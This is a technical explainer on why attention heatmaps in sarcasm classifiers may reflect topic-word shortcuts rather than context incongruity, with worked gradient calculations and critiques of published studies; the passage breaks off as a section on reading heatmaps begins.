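# When attention-based text classifiers rely on topic words instead of context

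## Attention, shortcuts and context incongruity

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as spam or not spam, or sarcastic or sincere. Many classifiers contain an attention mechanism, which computes a weighted average over the words of a text so that some words count more than others. Each word's attention weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights in one average sum to 1. Because the weights are easy to extract and draw, researchers often print a text as an attention heatmap, with each word shaded by its weight. Readers can easily take these heatmaps as evidence of what the model has understood.

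Sarcasm is a hard case for this kind of evidence. Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan (2017), in *The Role of Conversation Context for Sarcasm Detection in Online Interactions*, studied sarcastic replies together with the messages that they answered. In one exchange on Twitter a user writes that "plane window shades are open so that people can see if there is fire", and another user calls this "one more reason to feel really great". Now imagine two classifiers that read both messages as one text and correctly label the reply sarcastic. In the heatmap of one classifier the word "plane" has a weight of 0.70 and everything else is pale. In the heatmap of the other, "fire" has 0.35 and "great" has 0.40. (The weights are invented.)

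"Plane" is a topic word, which indicates what the exchange is about but not its tone. The reply is sarcastic because "fire" and "great" clash. An attention map that highlights "plane" may not show that a classifier has merely learned that people tend to be sarcastic about air travel, and one that highlights "fire" and "great" may not show that a classifier has recognized the clash.

### How attention weights arise

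Before attention comes into play, the network has turned each word into a vector, a list of numbers. In older designs a recurrent network, typically a long short-term memory network (LSTM), passes through the text in order and produces for word *i* a vector hᵢ that also carries information about the words before it. Many designs add a second pass from the last word to the first, so that hᵢ carries information about the later words too. Attention pooling then condenses all these vectors into one. The network computes a score sᵢ for each word. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues used, a small layer transforms hᵢ into a second vector, and the score is the dot product of that vector with another one, which the network learns in training and applies to every text. (Their units were mostly whole sentences; the arithmetic for words is the same.) A softmax function turns the scores into weights,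 and the weights define the average:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

v = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

The final layer takes only v as input. To choose between two labels, it computes z = w·v + b, where w and b are also learned, and a high z means "sarcastic".

If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the top score rises to 4, the weights become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The other two words lose most of their weight even though their own scores haven't changed, so a word can look pale in a heatmap because another word scored much higher. Researchers use the entropy of the weights to measure how evenly they are spread across the words.

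Substituting the average into the last step gives z = Σᵢ αᵢ (w·hᵢ) + b. Each word's contribution is the product of αᵢ and w·hᵢ, but the heatmap shows only αᵢ. A word with a weight of 0.70 adds nothing to z if w·hᵢ is zero, while a word with a weight of 0.10 adds 0.8 if w·hᵢ is 8. If the network processes the exchange in both directions, the vector of the first word also contains information about the words that follow, so a heavy weight on "plane" may bring in information about the fire. Training adjusts the attention scores by the same gradient as the rest of the network, which rewards correct labels regardless of whether the weights explain them well.

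Transformers, the design behind BERT and current large language models, use self-attention, which computes a separate weighted average for each word. Each layer derives a query, a key and a value vector from every word. The score of word *j* for word *i* is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, divided by a constant that keeps the scores in a moderate range. A softmax turns these scores into weights for averaging the values, and the result feeds into a new vector for word *i*. Each layer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, and the next layer repeats the process on their output. For the exchange about the plane, which has 21 words, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads computes 144 tables of 21 by 21 weights, or 63,504 weights (counting one vector per word). Drawing a single heatmap from such a model therefore requires choosing one head or averaging over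 many. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "plane" has also taken in information from the whole text several times.

### Shortcuts

The word "plane" may be serving as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave "shortcut" its usual technical sense by classifying decision rules according to how widely they generalize. Some rules fit only the training data, while others also work on new data from the same source. Shortcuts are in the second group, but they fail on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended solution would still work.

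Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters move the objects, it does no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because it comes from the same source as the training set and has the same arrangement. The network also could not have inferred from its training data that people wanted it to classify by shape, since location and shape both fitted the data perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer, so someone has to specify the task.

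They call the rule a shortcut and the feature behind it a shortcut feature. In work on text, "shortcut" often means the feature itself, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so a model that relies on it fails on other data. One of their examples is a collection of arguments in which BERT could beat chance at picking the right line of reasoning by detecting the word "not".

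### Context incongruity

For sarcasm, the intended solution can be described reasonably clearly. Joshi, Sharma and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Harnessing Context Incongruity for Sarcasm Detection*, start from the linguistic theory that sarcasm requires context incongruity, a clash between the literal meaning of an utterance and its context, or between two parts of the utterance. They call the incongruity explicit when the text contains sentiment words of opposite polarity, as in "I love being ignored". It is implicit when one side of the clash is a phrase that only implies a sentiment. Their example is a writer who loves a paper so much "that I made a doggy bag out of it". "Love" is the only sentiment word, and the reader has to infer the negative opinion from the phrase about the doggy bag.

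Implicit incongruity seems to be more common than explicit incongruity. Joshi and colleagues found both positive and negative words in about 11% of 18,141 sarcastic tweets, and when they read 50 sarcastic tweets, they judged 10 explicit and the rest implicit. A text can also contain both kinds of words without being sarcastic, as in "The movie starts slow but the climax is great." Sometimes sarcasm depends on facts outside the text. "Wow! You are so punctual" is sarcastic if said to someone who has just arrived an hour late. Their system could only compare a text with common knowledge, so it did not cover such cases.

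This is persuasive as a description of sarcasm, but the classifier that Joshi and colleagues built on it is weaker evidence that a model can use incongruity. Its best F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on their own collection of tweets was 0.888. But 4,170 of those 5,208 tweets were sarcastic, so labelling every tweet sarcastic would score 0.889, assuming that the F-score refers to the sarcastic class, as their figures suggest. On a collection where only 22% of the tweets were sarcastic, their system scored 0.61, well above the 0.36 from labelling every tweet sarcastic. The features therefore carry some information about sarcasm, but the F-scores don't show how much of it concerns incongruity.

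### Words that go with a label

A classifier can only pick up a topic word as a shortcut if the word is label-correlated, that is, if it occurs more often in texts of one label than in the others. The usual measure is the odds ratio. Take an invented collection of 1,000 sarcastic and 1,000 other texts, with a politician's name in 60 of the former and 20 of the latter:

| | Name present | Name absent |
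|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 60 | 940 |
| Other | 20 | 980 |

The odds of the name appearing are 60 to 940 in a sarcastic text and 20 to 980 in any other text, so the odds ratio is (60 × 980) / (20 × 940), or about 3.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. The name is a useful cue where it appears, since 75% of the 80 texts that contain it are sarcastic. But it appears in only 4% of all the texts. A program that labeled exactly those texts sarcastic would be right 52% of the time, so a classifier that relies on shortcuts needs many of them.

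The ratio does not account for sample size. Counts of 6 and 2 in two groups of 100 also give 3.1, and chance could easily produce them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) therefore keeps a pattern only if its association with a label passes a significance test, corrected for the number of patterns tried, and then replicates in a separate part of the data.

Such associations often come from the way researchers collect the texts. Nobody can read millions of tweets in search of sarcasm, so researchers use the writers' own hashtags as labels. Joshi and colleagues downloaded tweets with the hashtags #sarcasm and #sarcastic for one class and #notsarcasm and #notsarcastic for the other, then deleted these hashtags so that a classifier could not look them up. Ghosh and colleagues treated tweets without a sarcasm hashtag as non-sarcastic, including some with hashtags such as #happy or #hate. Deleting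 a hashtag does not remove the other words that often appear with it. If the people who write #sarcasm are mostly complaining about one politician that month, the politician's name stays in the text and is still associated with the label.

Keyword searches tie topic words to labels more directly. If a researcher finds sarcastic posts by searching for a much-mocked politician, and sincere posts some other way, the politician's name becomes a strong predictor of the label. The same happens when each label has its own source, such as a satirical site for one class and a newspaper for the other, because anything that distinguishes the two publications then predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal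 token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. They add that collecting more data does not solve the problem, since a systematic bias in the collection method recurs in every new batch.

### Correlation, attention and dependence

Counting how often a word appears with a label shows whether the two are correlated, and requires no model. Running the model and reading its attention weights shows whether it attends to the word, but attention is only one step of the model's computation. Neither method shows whether the prediction depends on the word. Testing that requires changing the word and checking whether the prediction changes.

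A pattern in the training data can be correlated with a label without a model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but they point out that this alone doesn't show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. A stronger pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, has an odds ratio of 10.01. They tested such patterns by having a language model edit them out of the sentences while preserving the correct label. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, met their criteria for relying on this stronger pattern. Three other patterns affected BERT's predictions but left RoBERTa's practically unchanged, although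 both models had trained on the same data. The edits often removed several suspect patterns at once, so a measured effect may overstate the effect of any single pattern, which makes the findings of no effect more credible.

The words a classifier attends to may also differ from the words its output depends on, as the formula for z showed. Ghosh and colleagues interpret their own attention weights as signs of contextual understanding, but they repeat a warning from earlier work that such interpretations need care because the classification need not rely on the weights alone.

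The picture with "plane" in the dark shade therefore shows where one average put most of its weight. It does not show that "plane" went with sarcasm in the training data, or that the label would change if the writer had been on a train. The picture with "fire" and "great" has the same gaps, and it also cannot show incongruity, which is a relation between two expressions, because a heatmap shades each word separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) makes the general point that scores for individual words cannot capture interactions between them. A crude classifier might add one point for "fire" and one for "great" and label a text sarcastic at two points. Its heatmap could look the same as that of a model that had detected the clash, but it would also label "great work putting out the fire" sarcastic.

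### Faithfulness and plausibility

People nevertheless find the second picture more convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. If a classifier relies on "plane", a heatmap that highlights "plane" is implausible but faithful, because it shows what the prediction depends on. It is also the more useful of the two heatmaps because it exposes a fault in the classifier.

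Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also reject the seemingly more objective test of whether people work better with the explanations than without them. In their imaginary counterexample, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

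Comparison with human highlights has the same weakness. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often quantify plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators. A close match shows only that the model and the annotators picked the same words. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather treat a heatmap as a claim to be tested, for instance by erasing the darkest words and checking whether the decision changes. Because an explanation simplifies the model, they expect any method to fail on some inputs. They therefore call for measuring degrees of faithfulness, by task and by type of input, instead of judging a method either faithful or unfaithful.

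### When a topic word is fair evidence

Proving that a prediction depends on a topic word does not show that the classifier is using a shortcut, because some words correlate with a label for good reason. Ravuru and Srivastava found that sentiment words in two collections of film reviews had average odds ratios of about 5, but they do not count these words as spurious because sentiment is what the task measures. A politician's name is less closely related to the task, but it can still be informative. People mock some politicians more than others, and a reader who sees the phrase "another triumph for open government" may need to know which minister it refers to before noticing any incongruity.

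A correlation that arises naturally can still mislead a classifier, however. Cows usually stand on grass, but Geirhos and colleagues still count grass as a shortcut for "cow" because a classifier that relies on it misses a cow on a beach. A topic word becomes a shortcut when the classifier uses it in place of what the task asks about. If the classifier uses a name in place of tone, its prediction stays the same when the tone changes, and is wrong when the tone doesn't match what the name predicts. In the invented counts above, three out of four texts with the politician's name were sarcastic. Suppose a newspaper runs the classifier on readers' comments about that politician. The name can no longer separate sarcastic comments from sincere ones, because all of them are about the same person, and a classifier that relies on it is biased towards "sarcastic" for every comment.

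## How training moves attention to single words

At the start of training, a classifier's attention scores are usually small random numbers, so every word in a text has about the same weight. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to reduce the error on the labelled texts. For attention pooling with a linear output, the older design described above, a short calculation shows which words gain weight.

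### The gradient of one attention layer

Write uᵢ for w·hᵢ, the evidence that word *i* supplies for the label "sarcastic", and leave out the constant b. The output is then

z = Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ

Differentiating the softmax with respect to the score sᵢ gives αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) for the change in the word's own weight and −αᵢαⱼ for the change in the weight of any other word *j*. Putting both into the sum gives

∂z/∂sᵢ = αᵢuᵢ − αᵢ Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ = αᵢ(uᵢ − z)

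A higher score for word *i* therefore raises z if the word's evidence is above the weighted average, and lowers z if it is below. For example, if a text has three words with u = (2.0, 0.2, 0.1) and equal weights, the average z is 0.77, and its derivatives with respect to the three scores are about +0.41, −0.19 and −0.22.

If the text is sarcastic, training should raise z. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yz)), where y is +1 for sarcastic texts and −1 for the others, one step of gradient descent changes the score by

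Δsᵢ = η y β αᵢ(uᵢ − z), with β = 1 / (1 + exp(yz))

Here η is the step size, and β shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes confident of the correct label. In the example β is 0.32, and a step of size 1 changes the weights from 0.333 each to 0.378, 0.313 and 0.309. Further steps widen the gap. The second word's evidence also favours the correct label, but the word loses weight because its evidence of 0.2 is below the average.

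In a sincere text the signs are reversed, so a word with evidence of 2.0 loses weight and a word with strongly negative evidence gains it. In both cases the formula compares a word's evidence only with the average of the whole text. It has no term for how well the word fits with any other particular word.

### From one text to a whole collection

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, followed these changes across a whole training set. In their simplest model, hᵢ is the word's embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs. Each word therefore has one attention score and one value of u across the training set, and the changes from all the texts that contain it add up. If a word occurs about equally often under both labels, the changes roughly cancel. A word that occurs mostly under one label gains attention, whichever label it is.

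The same process produces the evidence. The derivative of z with respect to uᵢ is αᵢ, so every sarcastic text raises the evidence of the words in it and every sincere text lowers it. This has to happen before any score can move, because uᵢ − z is zero as long as every u is zero. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) describes the same order for models built on LSTMs, which first learn to "translate" salient words into labels and only then attend to them.

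In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) proved that a single training step moves each word's embedding along the output vector by an amount roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative ones, divided by the total number of words in the collection. They then froze the embeddings and analysed the training of the vector that produces the attention scores, assuming that every text contains exactly one word that occurs under only one label and that all other words are equally common under both labels. If the direction of the scoring vector settles, the one-sided words get the top score, although neutral words may tie with them.

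The proof requires impractically long embeddings, with more than 10¹⁶² dimensions for 1,000 texts of 20 words, so the experiments are better evidence for the result. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer and a two-layer model on IMDB film reviews and Yelp reviews, after removing very common function words and rare words. In both models, words with more one-sided distributions tended to have higher attention scores.

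Sun and Lu also tested their analysis on real texts, using film reviews and newsgroup posts. They measured a word's one-sidedness as (f₊ − f₋) / (f₊ + f₋), where f₊ and f₋ are its frequencies under the two labels. In the invented example above, the politician's name appears in 60 sarcastic texts and 20 others, which gives a value of 0.5, their cut-off for a strongly one-sided word. Words beyond the cut-off generally had higher attention scores than evenly distributed words. When the task was to classify posts as being about hockey or baseball, the strongly one-sided words would largely be topic words, which are appropriate evidence for that task. The calculation is the same for sarcasm detection, because neither a word's frequencies nor the gradient depends on what the labels mean.

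The pattern also depends on a setting, λ, which divides all the attention scores. In a collection of short film reviews, with λ at 10, words typical of positive reviews and words typical of negative reviews both had higher attention scores than neutral words. With λ at 100, words typical of positive reviews had lower scores than neutral words, yet accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%. On the longer IMDB reviews, Sun and Lu raised λ to 10,000, which makes the attention weights practically equal. Accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 89.2% at λ = 10, and the predictions at the higher setting depended almost entirely on the evidence values. Attention heatmaps from the two classifiers would look very different despite their similar accuracy.

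Short texts can also produce odd heatmaps because a word can receive the largest weight even when its attention score is negative. In "is this progress", all three words had negative scores, but "progress" received the largest weight because its score was the least negative.

### Two gradient steps

Attention can be good at finding rare words that matter. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, studied this in an artificial task where each "text" consists of L random vectors. All the vectors are noise in negative examples, while in positive examples a few also contain a fixed signal vector multiplied by a strength θ. The positions of these few vary from example to example. The classifier is a single attention layer with a linear output, as in the calculation above.

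A classifier that averages the vectors dilutes the signal, so its error vanishes as the texts get longer only if the signal strength θ grows faster than √L. An attention layer with the best possible parameters only needs θ to stay above √(2 log L), roughly the size of the largest of L noise values. For L = 10,000, √L is 100 and √(2 log L) is about 4.3. If the softmax is replaced with a function that converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 separately, the required strength is again of the order of √L.

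These figures are for a layer with ideal parameters. To study training, Barnfield and colleagues set all the parameters to zero and took two gradient steps. The first step points the output vector partly towards the signal but leaves the scoring vector at zero, because the scoring vector can't change while the output vector is zero. The second step changes the scoring vector, usually enough for the layer to give extra weight to the vectors that contain the signal. The researchers then froze the scoring vector and fully fitted the output vector on a separate part of the data, so the two steps cover only the part of training in which the layer learns where to attend.

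The second step can also point the scoring vector the wrong way. With more examples per dimension, the vector gets closer to the direction of the signal or to its exact opposite. Like the sincere texts above, examples of pure noise push the scores in the opposite direction from examples that contain the signal, and they can have the larger effect if the step sizes are badly chosen. The layer then gives the informative vectors less weight than the rest. Barnfield and colleagues found that a poorly aligned layer can do worse than plain averaging, even with unlimited data for fitting the output.

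The theory assumes independent Gaussian noise, one signal vector shared by all positive examples, and a number of examples that grows in proportion to the dimension. Words in real texts are not independent, but for sarcasm the assumption of a single signal vector matters most. A politician's name that occurs mainly in sarcastic texts is close to what the theory describes, since it is informative wherever it appears. "Love" and "ignored", however, may be informative only in combination.

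### What a single average cannot compute

Imagine a tiny language in which every text combines an expression A ("love" or "hate") with a situation B ("being praised" or "being ignored"). A text is sarcastic exactly when the sentiments of A and B differ:

| | being praised | being ignored |
|---|---|---|
| love | sincere | sarcastic |
| hate | sarcastic | sincere |

Let each expression and each situation count as one word with a fixed vector. The output of the attention layer is

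z = (exp(s_A) u_A + exp(s_B) u_B) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

and the classifier labels the text sarcastic if z is greater than some threshold t. The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it gives an equivalent condition:

exp(s_A)(u_A − t) + exp(s_B)(u_B − t) > 0

The first term depends only on A and the second only on B. Call them f(A) and g(B). To label all four texts correctly, the classifier would need

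f(love) + g(ignored) > 0

f(hate) + g(praised) > 0

f(love) + g(praised) ≤ 0

f(hate) + g(ignored) ≤ 0

Adding the first two lines shows that the sum of all four values is positive, but adding the last two shows that it is zero or negative. So no choice of attention scores, evidence or threshold can satisfy all four conditions, however long the vectors are. Other words that appear in every text, such as "I", only add a constant.

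Now suppose a training set contains the four combinations equally often. "Love", "hate", "praised" and "ignored" each occur in as many sarcastic texts as sincere ones, so they are all neutral by Sun and Lu's measure. If some texts also name a politician, and most of those are sarcastic, the politician's name is the only word that training pushes consistently in one direction, so this layer would move its attention to the name.

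The proof requires all four combinations, but real collections are seldom so balanced. If nobody ever writes "I hate being praised", the layer can set f(love) and g(ignored) to 1 and f(hate) and g(praised) to −2. Only "love being ignored" then has a positive sum, so the classifier labels every text correctly just by adding up points for a positive word and an unpleasant situation, like the crude classifier that counted "fire" and "great". It would fail on the missing combination. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy on tweets that mostly praise unpleasant things without ever comparing the word with the situation.

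### Models that escape the proof

The argument assumes fixed word vectors, one weighted average and a linear output. Changing any of these can be enough to escape it.

With an LSTM, the vector for the last position can already contain the information that A and B clash. The evidence u at that position can then be enough to determine the label, so the attention weight can go there even if the last token is an exclamation mark. With a bidirectional encoder, any position could contain this information.

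A non-linear output can solve the task without useful attention. If positive words are represented by +1 and negative words by −1, and A and B are weighted equally, their average is 0 when they differ and +1 or −1 when they agree. An output unit that responds to values near 0 labels all four texts correctly, even though the heatmap is the same shade throughout.

Two averages are also enough, even with fixed vectors and a linear output. With the same +1 and −1, one average can put nearly all its weight on the more positive word and the other on the more negative word. Their difference is then about 2 when the words clash and 0 when they agree. A transformer's attention heads compute such averages in parallel, so the impossibility result does not apply to transformers.

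Gradient descent can find a relation between words when the model's design allows for one. Yang, Wang and Kailkhura (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*, trained a shallow transformer to recognise whether two designated words occur together. They proved that training from random starting values passes through two phases and comes close to the lowest possible loss. Co-occurrence is an easier target than a clash because a sum of separate points can detect it in a two-word text, as the three-combination example shows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only word frequencies. They conjecture that in deeper models the earlier layers learn relations between words, while later layers classify by the frequencies of the resulting combinations.

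### Comparing words in pairs

Before most of this theory existed, Tay, Luu and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning with Sarcasm by Reading In-between*, had objected that ordinary attention has no explicit way to compare words with each other. They built a sarcasm classifier that assigns a score to every pair of words. In the simpler of two versions, the score for words *i* and *j* with embeddings xᵢ and xⱼ is

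sᵢⱼ = W[xᵢ; xⱼ] + c

where [xᵢ; xⱼ] is one list placed after the other, and W and c are learned. For each word the model takes its highest score with any other word, and a softmax over these maxima gives the attention weights. The weighted average of the embeddings then joins the final vector of a separate LSTM, and both pass through a non-linear layer before the output.

This version compares words less than it seems to. W consists of one half, p, that applies to the first word and another half, q, that applies to the second, so sᵢⱼ = p·xᵢ + q·xⱼ + c. In a text of two words, the two scores are p·x₁ + q·x₂ + c and p·x₂ + q·x₁ + c. The softmax depends only on the difference between them, which is (p − q)·x₁ − (p − q)·x₂. Giving each word a score of its own, (p − q)·xᵢ, would produce exactly the same weights. With a linear output, the proof would therefore apply unchanged. (Tay and colleagues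 describe the table of scores as symmetrical, but that requires p = q, and then two words would always get equal weights.)

In a longer text, the word with the largest q·x is the best partner for every other word. It adds the same amount to all their scores, so the softmax cancels it out. That word cannot be its own partner, so it is paired with the word that has the second-largest q·x. Its weight therefore depends on which other words are present. With a third word in the text and carefully chosen numbers, the layer could separate the four combinations, but the pair score still cannot express that "love" clashes with "ignored" and agrees with "praised".

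The other version puts a non-linear step inside the score:

sᵢⱼ = W₂ ReLU(W₁[xᵢ; xⱼ] + c₁) + c₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two such units can compute the absolute difference between the sentiments of A and B, which is 2 for a clash and 0 for agreement if the sentiments are +1 and −1. Suppose the expression gets this difference as its score when paired with the situation, and the situation always gets 0 when paired with the expression. The attention weight of the expression is then 0.88 in a clash and 0.50 otherwise. If u is +1 for expressions and −1 for situations, z is 0.76 for a clash and 0 for agreement, so a threshold can separate them. The non-linear version therefore escapes the proof, even with a linear output. In this solution, the heatmap of "love being ignored" is dark only on "love", although the model has compared the sentiments of the expression and the situation.

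The proof doesn't apply to either version as a whole classifier, because both include an LSTM and a non-linear output. Whether the pair scores improve the results has to be tested. Tay and colleagues used six collections: tweets labelled by hashtag, tweets labelled by hand, posts from two Reddit forums whose writers marked sarcasm with "/s", and two sets of hand-labelled forum debates. The table gives the average F-score across the two labels, in percent. The bag-of-words model adds up the word embeddings, ignoring their order.

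| Collection | Mean words per text | Bag of words | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Linear pair scores | Non-linear pair scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, by hashtag | 18 | 79.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| Tweets, by hand | 14 | 64.1 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 70.1 |
| Reddit, films | 12 | 66.8 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Reddit, technology | 11 | 65.5 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
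| Debates, version 1 | 54 | 57.0 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| Debates, version 2 | 64 | 66.0 | 60.8 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

On all six collections, both pair models did better than every competitor, including two earlier sarcasm classifiers that the table leaves out. But the linear version, whose scores cannot express a clash, achieved most of the improvement. The non-linear version led by more than a point only on the tweets labelled by hashtag, which were by far the largest collection, with 44,017 training texts. The linear version led on the hand-labelled tweets, although its advantage in accuracy was just six more correct answers out of 390.

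Part of the improvement may come simply from the second route that the pair models add from the embeddings to the output. Any such route might help on long texts. On the debates, the plain LSTM did worse than the bag of words, probably because the texts were too long for it, as Tay and colleagues also suspect. A model that combined an LSTM with an unweighted average of the embeddings could have tested this explanation, but Tay and colleagues did not include one. On the Reddit films forum, the bag of words also came within three points of the best model, so much of what these classifiers could learn there was evidently available from single words.

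### What the heatmaps show

Tay and colleagues also claim that their model is easier to interpret, based largely on heatmaps of two sentences. In the sarcastic "I totally love being ignored !!", the non-linear pair model attended mainly to "love" and "ignored", while the LSTM with attention put all its weight on "!!". A third model, which applied ordinary attention directly to the embeddings without an LSTM, attended to "love" but not to "ignored". In the sincere "Being ignored sucks big time", the pair model attended mainly to "ignored" and "sucks", the LSTM with attention to "time", and the third model to words such as "big".

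Tay and colleagues call the weight on "time" impossible to interpret. It is much less puzzling because "time" and "!!" are the last items in their sentences, and an LSTM's last vector can carry information from the whole sentence. Tay and colleagues report the same pattern in many of the tweets and Reddit posts, and suggest that attention did not improve on the plain LSTM because it had learned to select the last vector. The two models' identical F-scores of 83.7 on the hashtag tweets fit this explanation. The heatmap doesn't show which words mattered, but the classifier may still have used both "love" and "ignored".

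The weight on "love" in the model without an LSTM is what the gradient calculation would predict if "love" is more common in tweets with a sarcasm hashtag. Tay and colleagues give no word counts, so this is a guess. The weight on "big" is harder to explain this way.

The pair model's heatmaps look the most sensible, but they show two dark words in both sentences. The reader has to work out that "love" and "ignored" clash while "ignored" and "sucks" agree. The shading comes from each word's highest pair score, so it does not show which partner produced the score. It also leaves out the LSTM, which contributes to the output separately. Two sentences are too few to establish a general pattern, and Tay and colleagues did not report changing "ignored" to "praised" to see whether the label changed too.

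Pairs of single words are also too small a unit for much sarcasm. In the earlier doggy bag example, no single word clashes with "love". *SAWS*, a code repository by marvel2120, implements a sarcasm model that instead divides a sentence into snippets, weights them and compares them for incongruity. The model starts from GloVe embeddings, which assign each word one vector of 100 numbers regardless of context, so the layers that build the snippets must compute what a phrase implies. A snippet vector can represent "made a doggy bag out of it" as a whole. But a classifier that only passed one weighted average of independently computed snippet vectors to a linear output could not reproduce the table of clashes with snippets in place of words, because the same four inequalities would apply. Comparing words or snippets within one message is also not enough when the other half of the clash is in someone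 else's message, as in the exchange about the plane.

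## Sarcastic replies in online conversations

The exchange about the plane window shades comes from a study in which Ghosh and colleagues asked whether a classifier detects sarcastic replies better when it is also given the message being answered, and whether its attention weights show which part of that message provoked the sarcasm. A year later, Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan repeated the analysis in *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018), with more data and a second test of the weights.

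### The data and the model

The first collection has 4,692 posts from online debates, half of them sarcastic, each paired with the post it answers. A reply counted as sarcastic if most of the crowd workers who labeled it saw sarcasm anywhere in it. The second has 25,991 replies from Twitter, of which 12,215 carried a hashtag such as #sarcasm or #irony, so its labels reflect what writers intended rather than what readers perceived, as in the first. The 2018 paper added 50,000 Reddit posts, half of which their writers had marked with "/s".

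The attention model contains two LSTMs, one for the earlier message and one for the reply. Both process sentences instead of words, and each sentence enters as the average of its word embeddings. Each LSTM has its own attention layer, which condenses the sentences into a single vector. Call the two vectors c (for the context) and r (for the reply). The classifier puts them side by side and passes them to a softmax layer. With two labels, and assuming that no further layer comes in between, as the description suggests, this amounts to

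z = p·c + q·r + b

where p, q and b are learned and a high z means "sarcastic".

Each attention layer has access to only one of the two messages. The weights in the earlier message depend only on its own sentences and on parameters that are the same for every text, so after training, that message's heatmap is the same whatever the reply.

The sum also limits how the classifier can combine the two messages. Suppose one person writes "the flight is on time" or "the flight is cancelled", and another answers "wonderful" or "how awful". "Wonderful" is sarcastic after the cancellation, and "how awful" is sarcastic after the good news. These exchanges follow the same pattern as the earlier table of "love", "hate", "praised" and "ignored", with whole messages in place of words. The first term of z depends only on the context and the second only on the reply, so by the same four inequalities, the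 model can't label all four exchanges correctly. It can get three right by adding points for bad news and for a cheerful answer.

Ghosh and colleagues argue for keeping the two messages in separate LSTMs because an incongruity between them might become "diffuse" if the network combined them too soon. That may be true, but this model combines the two only by addition.

### Comparing the weights with people's choices

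Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the attention weights were highest for the sentences that provoked sarcasm. They took 85 sarcastic replies from the forum test set, all answering posts of three to seven sentences. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read each pair of post and reply and marked the sentence or sentences that had triggered the sarcasm. In 41% of the pairs, the sentence with the highest attention weight was also the workers' majority choice.

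If the workers had settled on one sentence, a random pick would match it 33% of the time in a post of three sentences and 14% in a post of seven. The 41% result is above that range, but perhaps not by much. Earlier posts in the forum collection average 3.2 sentences, so many of those in the 85 pairs were probably about that short. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 52%. The workers could also mark several sentences, and in 43% of cases they marked three. If the majority vote left two acceptable sentences in a post of five, a random pick would succeed 40% of the time. A comparison with a simple rule, such as always choosing the longest or last sentence, would have been more informative than these figures, but the paper doesn't include one.

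The workers also disagreed with each other. According to the 2018 paper, all five marked exactly the same sentences in only 3% of the pairs, and in 58% they made three or four different selections. How closely the attention weights match the workers' selections is therefore weak evidence for or against the weights.

The second test, which Ghosh and colleagues ran on 60 of the forum pairs and 100 pairs from Reddit, is easier to interpret. Workers had to pick exactly one sentence of each reply as sarcastic. The model's top-weighted sentence matched the majority choice in 25% of the forum pairs and 13% of the Reddit pairs. These replies also had three to seven sentences, so the Reddit result is slightly below the 14% that random picking would achieve even if every reply had seven. The researchers suggest that many Reddit posts contain more than one sarcastic sentence. But this would only bring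 the match rate closer to chance, unless they counted pairs without a clear majority as misses, which could push it below chance. The workers' agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.65 and 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

The workers then marked what had provoked the sarcastic sentence. The match was better here, at 51% for the forum and 30% for Reddit. However, even a perfect match with human highlights would only establish plausibility.

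### Three readings of the heatmaps

Ghosh and colleagues then looked at individual heatmaps and interpreted the high weights in three ways.

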